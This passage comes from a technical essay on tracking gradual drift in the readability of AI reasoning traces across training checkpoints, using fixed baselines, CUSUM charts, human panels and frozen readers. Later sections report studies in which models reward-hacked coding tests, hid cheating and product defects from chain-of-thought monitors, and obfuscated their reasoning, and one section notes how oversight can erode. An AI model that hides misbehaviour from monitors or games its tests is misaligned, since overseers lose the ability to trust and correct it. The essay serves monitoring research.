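| 4 | 92.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 (alarm) |
| 40 | 74.0% | 0.5 | 20.0 |

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one never sets off the alarm, even though the reader has lost 20 points by the end. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed baseline sets it off at the fourth checkpoint.

The forty falls add up to the full 20 points, so the pairwise comparisons together capture the total drift. Developers lose that information when they record each result only as "no alarm" and discard the size of the fall.

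Slow change of this kind occurs in real runs. In the Korean run described earlier, the share of Korean words fell by 2.7 points over 2,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the average fall between checkpoints would have been 0.14 points. In the Ukrainian run, by contrast, most of the fall came within about 150 steps, so comparing neighbouring checkpoints would have caught it easily.

An alarm that never goes off may also be removed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies safety methods from other industries to the way AI companies use coding agents internally. It lists sensible-looking adjustments that could together weaken oversight, including deleting monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. It also notes that reviewers judge each code change separately, so nobody checks the combined effect. The analysis relies on public documents,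 and according to the paper, only the developers have the data to confirm whether oversight is drifting in this way.

### Dialect chains

Human languages show a similar pattern across space rather than time. The traditional rural dialects of the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and Switzerland formed what linguists call a dialect continuum. People in neighbouring villages could generally understand each other, even across the Dutch-German border, but a villager from the Dutch coast and one from the Alps could not if each spoke only the local dialect.

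A monitor that developers recalibrate at every checkpoint can miss slow drift because it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. *Dialect Areas and Dialect Continua* (2001), by Wilbert Heeringa and John Nerbonne, examines a similar problem in dialects. The linguists Jack Chambers and Peter Trudgill had imagined a traveller who walks from village to village and notices only small changes. Heeringa and Nerbonne asked whether comparing each village only with the last one might mislead such a traveller. They compared pronunciation in 27 Dutch towns and villages and found that geography accounted for between 65% and 81% of the differences.

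Along the chain of dialects, differences were larger than distance alone would predict at the borders of well-established dialect areas. Similarly, a change of training recipe can produce a jump between two checkpoints.

### Why small steps in one direction add up so fast

The gap between the two kinds of comparison is even wider with KL divergence. Suppose each checkpoint differs from the one before by 0.001 nats. After 50 checkpoints, the divergence from the starting model could be about 0.05 nats if the steps point in random directions, or about 2.5 nats if they all point in the same direction.

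To see why, describe the model by a single setting and let δ be a small change in it. The divergence D(δ) between the old and new models is zero when δ = 0 and positive on either side. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so the term proportional to δ vanishes and the first term that remains is the square:

D(δ) ≈ ½ F δ²

Here F, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the model's probabilities respond to the setting. After n equal steps in one direction, the total change is nδ, so

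D(nδ) ≈ ½ F (nδ)² = n² × D(δ)

For 50 steps of 0.001 nats, that gives 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5 nats.

If the steps are independent and equally likely to go either way, we have to square their sum:

(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ² + cross terms

Each cross term, such as 2δ₁δ₂, is as likely to be negative as positive, so the cross terms average to zero. The expected divergence is then n × D(δ), or 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 nats. The same reasoning works for a model with billions of weights, where F becomes a matrix.

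Total drift is much larger if the steps share even a slight tendency in one direction. If a tenth of each step's 0.001 nats lies in a constant direction and the rest is random, then over 2,500 steps the constant part contributes 2,500 × 0.0001 = 0.25 nats and the random part contributes √2,500 × 0.0009 = 0.045 nats. The total is about 0.3 nats, six times the 0.05 nats that purely random steps would produce.

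The approximation fails when the total change is large enough that F varies along the way. Suppose a model starts out using "check" and "marinade" half the time each, and the odds of "marinade" grow by 9.4% per checkpoint. The divergence over the first step is 0.001 nats. After 50 steps, the model uses "marinade" 98.9% of the time. The divergence with the starting model first is then about 1.6 nats, while the approximation gives 2.5. With the new model first, the divergence is 0.63 nats and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

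Measuring divergence from the starting model works better when the change is spread over many choices. If a trace contains 1,000 independent choices between two equally common words, the whole trace diverges by 2.5 nats when the probability of one word in each pair rises from 50% to only about 53.5%. A reader would hardly notice that, so a large divergence is a reason to look at the traces, not proof that they have become illegible.

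Developers have the weights of each checkpoint, so they can estimate the divergence between any two and check whether the model is drifting randomly or in a steady direction. The divergence between the first and last checkpoints, divided by the sum of the divergences between consecutive checkpoints, is about 1 for random steps and about 50 for 50 steps in a straight line. In o3, terms for graders and overseers became more common as reinforcement learning went on, which suggests a steady direction, but in OLMo-3 the use of "wait" rose and then fell.

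### Why one pair of checkpoints isn't enough

Sampling noise makes a slow fall even harder to detect. If a reader can follow 94% of 1,000 traces at one checkpoint and the true share at the next is 93.5%, the difference between the two measured shares has a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is roughly twice the size of the fall, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect it only about 12% of the time.

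The number of traces needed drops quickly as the total change grows. These figures are for an 80% chance of detection:

| True fall from 94% | Traces needed at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 29,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 120 |

Waiting for four checkpoints and then comparing the latest with the first takes about a fourteenth as many traces per checkpoint as comparing each checkpoint with the previous one. Using the same prompts each time also helps, because some of the noise comes from prompts that happen to be hard.

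Noise can also make a monitor appear to get worse when it hasn't. OpenAI's monitorability tests include one for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In one frontier reinforcement-learning run, the monitor's score on this test (g-mean²) seemed to fall at later steps. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to a statistical artefact. For each problem, the test compares 30 attempts with a planted intervention to 30 without it, and it had kept every problem where the intervention seemed to have any effect. By late in training the real effect was close to zero, so many of the remaining problems had been kept by chance, and the monitor's score was lowered for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened.

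The revised analysis uses 60% of the attempts to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 40% to score it, so the same lucky attempts can't both qualify a problem and affect its score. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified under this method, too few to report a score. The apparent trend was false in one of the few published cases where a monitoring score was followed through a real frontier run.

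### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have long had to detect small, lasting changes. The usual quality-control chart judges each measurement separately, and small shifts and drifts can take a long time to show up on it, according to *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP. In the guide's example, the average of a simulated series of colour readings from a printed test page shifts by one standard deviation, and the chart gives no signal.

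In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the deviations up. The running total of lost expressions in the previous section was a simple version of this cumulative-sum, or CUSUM, chart. In the form given by *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, each measurement x is first expressed as a number of standard deviations from the target:

y = (x − target) / standard deviation

To detect a fall, the chart keeps the total

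Cᵢ = max( 0, Cᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k )

and signals when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up. Its usual value is half the shift that one wants to detect quickly, so k = ½ for a shift of one standard deviation.

Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. Statisticians describe both effects by the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of samples before an alarm. The next table gives approximate run lengths for k = ½. With 1,000 traces per checkpoint and a target of 94%, one standard deviation is 0.75 percentage points.

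| Rule | Checkpoints between false alarms | Delay after a lasting fall of 0.4 points | Delay after a lasting fall of 0.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 120 | 17 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 | 27 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 | 38 | 10 |
| Any single reading 3 standard deviations low | 740 | 160 | 44 |

With h = 5, the cumulative chart gives fewer false alarms than the single-reading rule and still detects both falls about four times as fast, but the delay may be too long for a short run. The chart gives one false alarm every 940 checkpoints on average, so a developer who runs twenty such charts over 40 checkpoints, for different readers and kinds of task, should expect nearly one false alarm per run.

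For a steady decline of 0.1 standard deviations per checkpoint, again ignoring noise, the chart with h = 5 signals at checkpoint 15 and the single-reading rule at about checkpoint 31. This works only if the target stays fixed. If developers replace the target with the latest reading at every checkpoint, each deviation is only 0.1, which is less than the allowance of ½, so the total never builds up.

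The target also has to be accurate. If it comes from only 1,000 traces, there is about a one in six chance that it is at least 0.75 points too high. The chart would then probably raise a false alarm within about ten checkpoints. Scoring 100,000 baseline traces would reduce the target's standard error to under 0.1 points, and developers would need to do this only once.

### Gradual drift in machine learning

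In machine learning, concept drift means change over time in the data a system works on. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (2021) distinguishes two slow kinds. In incremental drift, the data move steadily away from the old pattern. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns both occur for a while, in changing proportions. A term whose meaning shifts little by little fits the definition of incremental drift, and "marinade" slowly replacing "check" fits that of gradual drift.

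Most detectors compare a recent window of data with a reference window. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) sorts detectors partly by the kind of reference window they use, and *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both main kinds. For one data set, it slides the two windows forward together, comparing each stretch of data with the stretch just before it. For data from the online retailer Trendyol, it compares every stretch with a fixed set from before the drift, which takes much less computing.

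Window size also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows are better at detecting sudden drift but might not capture gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers changes in recorded business processes, adds that small windows risk false alarms. It describes gradual drift as harder to detect than sudden drift because the new version of the process has no particular starting point. One tool in the survey requires users to choose the drift type in advance, and its gradual setting reports sudden changes as gradual ones.

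Some detectors avoid a fixed window size by keeping all their samples until they detect drift. Until then, they behave much like detectors with a fixed baseline. But if they restart the comparison from the new level after each alarm, a reader's score that falls 2 points before each of ten alarms will have fallen 20 points in total.

Resetting the baseline makes sense for most of the systems these methods serve. If customers change what they buy, a program that predicts sales should learn the new pattern and forget the old one. But people who read reasoning traces don't change along with the model, so the old pattern remains relevant. These findings come from classifiers, shops and business records, and applying them to traces is an inference, though small differences add up in the same way.

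### When the monitor changes too

So far only the threshold or the reference has moved, but in practice the reader often changes too. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

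A monitor from the same family as the model it watches may have learned the same odd vocabulary from the same training data. Developers might also train it on recent traces, so that it keeps up. Either way, it could go on understanding text that people no longer can. Suppose developers score an early and a late checkpoint with both the original monitor and the current one, with these invented results:

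| | Original monitor | Current monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Early traces understood | 94% | 97% |
| Late traces understood | 74% | 94% |

A developer who always uses the latest monitor sees 94% at both the start and the end and concludes that nothing has changed. The original monitor's score falls 20 points between the two checkpoints. The current monitor's score falls only 3 points between the same two sets of traces, but rerunning it on the early traces would still reveal some of the decline.

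If the current monitor interprets 94% of the late traces correctly, as its stable score suggests, it may catch misbehaviour as well as the old monitor did. But people have lost the ability to check its work by reading the traces themselves.

Some evidence makes this scenario plausible. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study in which Zhu and others prompted models to compress text into a form that people can't read but models can, with little loss. The gap between human and machine readers can therefore be large, although this compression was prompted and didn't arise in training. OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability also relied on an OpenAI monitor. But if Sullivan and Koller are right that sibling runs drift apart, shared training doesn't guarantee shared wording.

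Changing the reader can hide drift even when the old and new readers rank models the same way, because a correlation between rankings ignores the level of the scores. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and colleagues found that two weak readers ranked the legibility of twelve models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. On a subset of problems, stronger readers, including some from the same family as a model under test, also agreed well with Phi-3-Mini (0.74 to 0.93). If a new reader understood every model's traces 20 points better, the rankings would stay the same, but the switch would hide a 20-point decline over time.

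No published study seems to have tracked human readers, an original monitor and an updated monitor through the same training run, so the hidden loss of readability remains an inference. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* raises a related worry, which is also an inference. As a coding agent's work accumulates in a company's code, tests and documentation, reviewers come to judge what is normal partly by that work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the company's tests may absorb the bias and fail to catch it.

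Monitors can change without anyone intending it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a monitor calibrated last quarter may look the same to its users while sending different cases to human reviewers. It recommends keeping records that link every verdict to the version of the monitor that produced it. Without these records, a developer can't tell whether a change in the number of alarms came from the model or from the monitor.

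### When recalibration is right

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* treats pairing a new model with an old monitor as a hazard, because the model's behaviour changes suddenly while the monitor's settings still suit the previous model. A threshold that flags too many harmless traces is also a poor safeguard, because reviewers will stop reading carefully.

A fixed baseline also gives false alarms when the tasks change. Suppose a reader can follow 97% of a model's arithmetic traces and 82% of its programming traces, and neither figure changes during training. Developers start with 80% arithmetic and later move to 40%:

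start: 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 82% = 94%

later: 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 82% = 88%

The average falls by 6 points, three times the drop that triggers the alarm in the earlier example, even though the wording is no harder to follow on either kind of task. Comparing checkpoints separately on arithmetic and programming removes the false alarm, as does using a fixed set of test prompts kept separate from the training data.

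Developers can keep the daily alarm useful by resetting its threshold as often as they like, and still detect slow drift, provided they save the old thresholds. In the bell-curve example, each reset raises the threshold by 0.05 standard deviations. The number of alarms stays almost constant, but the list of past thresholds shows the full rise of nearly two standard deviations.

OpenAI has done something similar with its released models. Guan and colleagues went back and added results from the full set of monitorability tests to the system cards (the safety documents published with each model) for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Readers can therefore compare a new model's score with o3's as well as its immediate predecessor's, which could reveal a decline too slow to notice from one model to the next.

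A new kind of task has no baseline from early in training. If a model starts writing traces for chip design only halfway through, the earliest traces available for comparison come from the first checkpoint that could do the work, and their wording may already have drifted from readable English.

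## Tying legibility to a fixed human reference

The people who have to read the traces are a better reference than the first checkpoint of a run. The first checkpoint is convenient, but its wording may already be odd, because many models begin reinforcement learning from traces that an earlier model wrote. Developers can measure how well people understand each checkpoint's traces, or they can train the model to keep its wording close to human language. Unlike measurement, training changes the model, which can learn to satisfy a scorer without becoming easier for anyone else to follow.

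### A panel of people

A human panel reads traces and answers questions about them. For the pens problem, researchers might remove the last line and ask the panel which answer the trace leads to, or insert an arithmetic error and ask the panel to find it. They can check the replies without interpreting the trace themselves. A question like "Who is the librarian?" matters more for safety, but the researchers may not know the answer either.

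Comprehension questions test legibility better than asking people whether a trace seems clear, because fluent nonsense can seem clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge whether a model's solutions to school arithmetic problems were correct. Some solutions came from a model that had learned to write convincing wrong ones, so a reader who accepted every tidy solution would have scored badly.

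The questions and scoring rules can stay the same for years, but the panel changes as members leave and the rest learn the traces' vocabulary. Someone who has read 300 traces knows that "the librarian" is the grader, so the panel's score may hold steady even when a newcomer would be lost. English barely changes during a training run, but technical slang changes faster, and people who use chatbots every day may pick up expressions from them.

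Panels also take many hours of paid reading. If two people read each of 500 traces and spend six minutes on each, one session takes 100 hours, and it can reliably detect only a fall of about five points or more. Readers can inflate the score by guessing from the problem alone, so a control group should see the problems without the traces. If 70% of the control group's answers are right and 94% of the panel's are, the traces account for only 24 points. Paid readers might also paste the traces into a chatbot, and the score would then measure how well a language model reads the traces instead of how well people do.

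### Solutions written by people

An archive of human solutions to the same problems shows what score to expect from readable text. If the panel can answer questions about only 85% of the human solutions to some hard problems, then 83% is a good score for a model's reasoning traces on those problems. Developers can also calculate the probability each checkpoint assigns to the archived texts, which tracks changes in Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift.

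Fixed reference texts can become irrelevant as the training tasks change. Solutions to competition problems, for example, are little help once a model is being trained on chip design. The style of the texts also affects the measured distance, since a clipped trace is far from a textbook but close to scratch work. Collecting realistic scratch work is slow because experts have to write down their thoughts as they go, although they need to do it only once.

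It is becoming harder to be sure that humans wrote the texts in an archive. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that some web pages in their base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To make readable example traces, they had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style and had a language model rewrite more in the same way. Such traces may suit training, but using them as the archive would mean comparing the model partly with itself. Texts from before chatbots are safer. Developers also need to keep the archive out of the training data, because a model that has memorised the texts will assign them high probability however it writes its own traces.

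### Frozen readers

A frozen reader is a model whose weights never change, so it can't learn the drifting vocabulary. Running it on traces from every checkpoint takes little compute. Developers also have to freeze its prompt, sampling settings and software, and an open model on their own machines is safer than one they rent from a company that may withdraw it. But new tasks can involve material missing from the reader's training data. A reader trained in 2024 has seen nothing about a programming library released in 2026, so its score may fall on clear traces that use the library.

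A constant bias in the model reader doesn't affect the measured fall in legibility, as when it follows 8 percentage points more of the traces than people do at both the first and the latest checkpoint. But if the bias grows with the drift, because the model can interpret odd wording that people can't understand, it understates the fall.

A model used as a reader is most likely to overestimate how legible a trace is to humans when it resembles the model that wrote the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) splits a monitor's error into two parts: how badly it predicts what the model will do after a given trace, and how badly it judges that behaviour. A copy of the model predicts its behaviour perfectly, even if the trace is in a private code. The copy could therefore be a good monitor, but its success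 wouldn't show that a human could read the trace.

Averaging several frozen readers reduces errors that they don't share. If each reader's error has standard deviation s and any two readers' errors have correlation ρ, the average of m readers has an error of

s × √( (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m )

With s = 6 points, five readers reduce the error to 2.7 points if their mistakes are independent, but only to 4.6 points if ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, even a hundred readers leave an error of 4.3 points. Readers from different developers should therefore reduce the error more than many versions of one model.

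The readers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* largely agreed on which models were more legible, but they might all be able to read garbled text that people can't. A model could also raise its score with every reader by stating its answer at the start of each trace.

### A measuring protocol

People are the real standard, but frozen readers take few resources to run, so it makes sense to use both. Before the run starts, the developer fixes the prompts, the questions, where to cut the traces and the set of readers. The developer then stores several thousand traces from the first checkpoint. The frozen readers score every checkpoint. A human panel also scores traces at the first checkpoint, at every tenth one after that, and whenever the training recipe changes.

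At each session, every person reads a shuffled mixture of new traces, first-checkpoint traces and human solutions, without labels. Nobody gets the same problem twice. Suppose the panel answers the following share of questions correctly:

| | First session | Session at checkpoint 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 96% | 92% |
| First-checkpoint traces | 94% | 90% |
| Checkpoint-40 traces | – | 78% |

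After adjusting for the change in panel, the model's score fell 12 points from the first checkpoint. With 500 traces of each kind, the 95% range for that fall is about 7 to 17 points. The raw score fell 16 points, from 94% to 78%, but the later panel also did 4 points worse on the old traces, which hadn't changed.

Retesting the panel on old traces shows whether it has become better or worse at reading in general, but not whether its members have learned the model's new vocabulary, because the old traces don't contain it. Each session therefore needs some newcomers, whose results should be reported separately. Blinding will be imperfect because panelists can guess from words such as "marinade" that a trace comes from late in training, but questions with definite answers leave less room for bias than ratings of clarity do.

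If the frozen readers' score falls by only 3 points over the same period, they can probably still understand wording that people can't follow. The developer should then rely on the panel and treat the frozen readers' scores as too high.

### Charging the model for moving away

During reinforcement learning, developers can hold a model's language in place by penalising distance from a reference model, normally a copy saved before the training began. Training then tries to maximise

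average reward − β × D(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model, π_ref the reference and D the KL divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the price of moving away. If r(y) is the reward for response y, the best possible model gives that response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

It keeps the reference's habits except where a change earns reward, and a lower price allows larger changes.

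The model in the earlier example introduces 10% of its checks with "marinade". If attempts with that word succeed 52% of the time and others 50%, and these rates stay fixed, the penalty limits growth in the odds of "marinade" to a factor of exp(0.02/β). If the developer replaces the reference with the latest checkpoint, the odds can grow by the same factor again.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β set to 0.001. It replaced the reference every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 stretches. The table shows the highest share that "marinade" could reach under each arrangement.

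| β | Same reference throughout | New reference for each of 26 stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A real run may end long before it reaches these limits. Still, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 almost stops the word from spreading when the reference is fixed, but lets it take over when the reference moves. At DeepSeek's coefficient, the penalty hardly restrains the word with either reference, and R1-Zero's traces did become hard to read despite the penalty.

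DeepSeek moved the reference because a model trained for thousands of steps can end up far from where it started, and the developers wanted to leave it room to explore. ProRL, a recipe for very long runs, also resets its reference periodically. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that reasoning models diverge so much that the restriction is unnecessary. That is reasonable if accuracy is the only goal, but for legibility the divergence is the problem. *UloRL* (2025) also removes the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

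These recipes keep another restraint called clipping, which stops rewarding increases in a word's probability beyond a set limit in each update. DAPO raises the limit from 20% to 28% so that rare words can gain probability more easily. If training raised the probability of "marinade" by the full limit at every update, the word would go from 1% to 50% in 16 updates instead of 22. Clipping compares the model only with its own recent version, so it limits how fast the model drifts but not how far.

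Even when the reference is fixed and the penalty is heavily weighted, it keeps the model close to another model rather than to human writing. If the starting model already calls its grader "the librarian", the penalty helps preserve that usage.

### Rewarding the right language

DeepSeek dealt with R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese by adding a reward during R1's training equal to

words in the target language / all words in the trace

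A correct answer earns 1 point. An all-English trace adds 1 point, and a half-English trace adds 0.5. DeepSeek compared runs with and without this language reward and found that mathematics scores were about the same, while coding scores were slightly worse with it. The reward only affects which language the model uses, so it doesn't prevent drift within English.

R1 also started from a small set of readable example traces. This table follows its accuracy through the main stages.

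| | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

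R1 eventually regained what it had lost on AIME, but it finished 9 points below R1-Zero on the Chinese competition. On programming, it was well ahead from the start. None of these differences measures how much readability lowers performance, because the two models differ in much more than their wording, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the early losses to the small number of examples.

### Going back to human text

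Some researchers tried to prevent language drift by returning to human text throughout training. One method, supervised self-play, combines training for reward with supervised training on the original human examples. It needs good examples that resemble the task.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) proposed an alternative that needs human text only at the start. The researchers copied a small model that had learned from human examples, trained the copy for reward, and had it write new examples. The original then imitated those examples for a limited number of steps and became the starting point for the next round. Because it imitated them only briefly, it tended to learn the regular patterns and miss the inconsistent ones. The idea comes from research on how human languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the last.

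They tested this on a game in which a speaker describes an object's five properties, using one word for each. The copy trained for 1,000 steps and the original imitated it for 400. The method beat both plain reward training and supervised self-play at solving the task and at keeping the words' original meanings.

Seeded iterated learning has no fixed human reference after the first round, however, so an odd word that the copy uses consistently could survive. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that models trained this way gave human text a lower probability than models from supervised self-play did. Supervised self-play resisted drift at first but collapsed late in training. The paper combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

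R1's training included a similar cycle on a much larger scale. After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected the model's correct traces, discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and used about 600,000 of the rest for supervised training. This filter removes visibly messy traces but would miss those that look readable but use words with shifted meanings.

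### Training for a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues used a small model, the verifier, as the reader during training. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a larger model in two roles. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it rated as correct. They trained the next verifier on a mixture of these solutions, so the verifier gradually became harder to fool.

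As training went on, human readers became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. A model trained only for correct answers was more accurate than the helpful one, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax", and it shrank in later rounds.

This is good evidence that what helps a small model read can also help people. But the sneaky results show that the same training can produce wrong solutions that people accept. The verifier also changes from round to round, so it can't serve as a fixed measure of legibility.

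### Making the trace predict the output

A more recent method rewards a model if its trace helps to predict what it does next. For each prompt the model writes a group of traces and outputs, and the reward for one of them is

(1 / output length) × ln [ P(output | its own trace) / average P(output | each trace in the group) ]

This estimates the mutual information between trace and output, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Suppose the model writes four traces, and the output "31" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If "31" has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero, however clear the traces are. The method therefore provides little training signal on problems where every attempt leads to the same output.

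The model itself supplies these probabilities, so a private code would be rewarded as much as English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a limit on how far the output after any trace can move from what the starting model would have written. This discourages the model from giving a trace a new meaning, but it also preserves any private meanings the starting model already had. They tested the method on models whose traces had become less useful in three ways.

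Researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to write shorter traces, then tried to repair the resulting damage. A language model gave each trace a single score from 0 to 4 that covered both completeness and legibility.

| Questions | Before compression | After compression | After repair | Length savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82% |
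| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 73% |

The method recovered between a quarter and just over half of the loss. Simply rewarding longer traces was competitive with it, so this is the least impressive of the three results.

**Pressure from a monitor.** A small Qwen model learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and it learned to keep this out of its reasoning traces.

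| | Before repair | Mutual information with the limit | Mutual information without it | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 64.4% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 3.9% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 3.0% |

With the limit, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. A developer who chose on monitorability alone, as measured by g-mean², would pick the version without the limit (0.44 versus 0.36), even though it wrote fewer than half as many working programs.

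Synthetic training documents had taught a customer-service version of GPT-OSS-120B to hide product defects. The documents also stated that a monitor read the model's traces and that the model might be shut down if caught. The model learned to disguise its reasoning without seeing any examples of this. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5% of conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%. The traces stayed about the same length.

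These are strong results for monitoring but weak evidence about language drift. In the earlier study, traces from programming models trained only for reward scored 0.81 out of 4 for completeness and 4.00 for legibility. Adding a monitor and the mutual-information reward raised completeness to 2.60, but legibility was already at its maximum and barely changed, at 3.99. Anwar and colleagues list poor legibility as a separate problem that needs more work. Language models did all the reading in these tests, so nobody knows how much the method helps people.

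### What the restraints cost

Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift also caps reward, but not by how much. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with their theorem, and DeepSeek measured a slight loss. Keeping a small Llama model in Ukrainian lowered accuracy more, by about 9 points. The mutual-information method preserved or improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME. There is no clean figure for the KL penalty. DAPO raised AIME accuracy from 30% to 50%, but the published breakdown attributes gains to other changes and doesn't test the penalty separately.

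None of these restraints caps the theorem's measure of distance from human language, so the results neither confirm nor refute the theorem. But they suggest that the loss can be acceptably small on the tasks tested so far. The theorem is more relevant to harder tasks, for which readable solutions may be rare.

A lower reward can also be an improvement if the automatic check is easy to cheat, because the restraint that lowered it may be removing the cheating. In the programming test, the reward came from the visible tests. After the repair, the share of programs that passed them fell from 97.5% to 75.2%, while the share that really worked more than quadrupled.

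### Readable text that hides the computation

A more serious objection is that a model may learn to write a pleasant account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that pressure on traces can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that traces are informative partly because training treats them as private and does not punish the model for its thoughts. Rewarding readable traces makes them less private.

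However, traces can be dishonest even when they aren't trained on directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on answers alone can also obfuscate the traces, because its effects carry over to them. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. In one of the earlier mutual-information experiments, a mathematics model could earn full reward by giving any negative number. Without any pressure from a monitor, it learned to write sensible-looking working followed by a negative answer, and its traces scored 3.97 out of 4 for legibility.

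The risk probably depends on the kind of pressure put on the trace. A penalty for revealing cheating directly favors traces that hide it. A reward for writing in English doesn't depend on what the trace reveals, so it should be less dangerous, although nobody has shown that it is safe at large scale. DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward that covered both its traces and its answers, which is closer to the first kind of pressure. DeepSeek warns that R1's habit of reasoning as "I" reflects the company's design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

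Developers can test whether a trace influences the output by shortening it and checking whether the output changes. After the mutual-information repair, the programming model's traces had more influence on its programs and described them more accurately, but the traces' measured influence didn't increase on three safety tests. Developers need a check like this alongside legibility scores, since a legible trace can still be unfaithful.

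Korbak and colleagues accept that training on traces could sometimes be worth a small loss of monitorability if it made a model much safer. That trade is reasonable only if the developer can still measure the loss.

### Keeping the test out of training

Training a model to produce traces that a reader scores highly also rewards traces that the reader overrates. Suppose a reader's score for a trace is the sum of the trace's true legibility and the reader's error, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If training favours the highest-scoring trace out of every ten, the original reader's scores for the chosen traces will be about 11 points above average. Only half of that gain comes from true legibility, so a new reader with independent errors would find an improvement of about 5 points.

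A model can also adapt if it knows how the scorer works. In a stress test of the mutual-information reward, Anwar and colleagues told the model that the scorer gives higher scores to reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the score for completeness fell slightly. In the later paper, deleting such copies hardly affected monitorability, so the gains there were real, though nobody could have known that from the reward alone.

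Even when the reward formula doesn't include a reader's judgments, developers who try ten training recipes and keep the one whose traces the panel likes best are also selecting for the panel's quirks. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar pressure that builds up over successive runs when developers use a monitor to find and fix faults in training.

Kirchner and colleagues used small verifiers for training and people for testing. Developers could divide frozen readers in a similar way, using some for training and everyday decisions and reserving at least one for the end of the run. Once they have used the reserved reader's score to choose a checkpoint or change the training recipe, they need a fresh reader for the next test.
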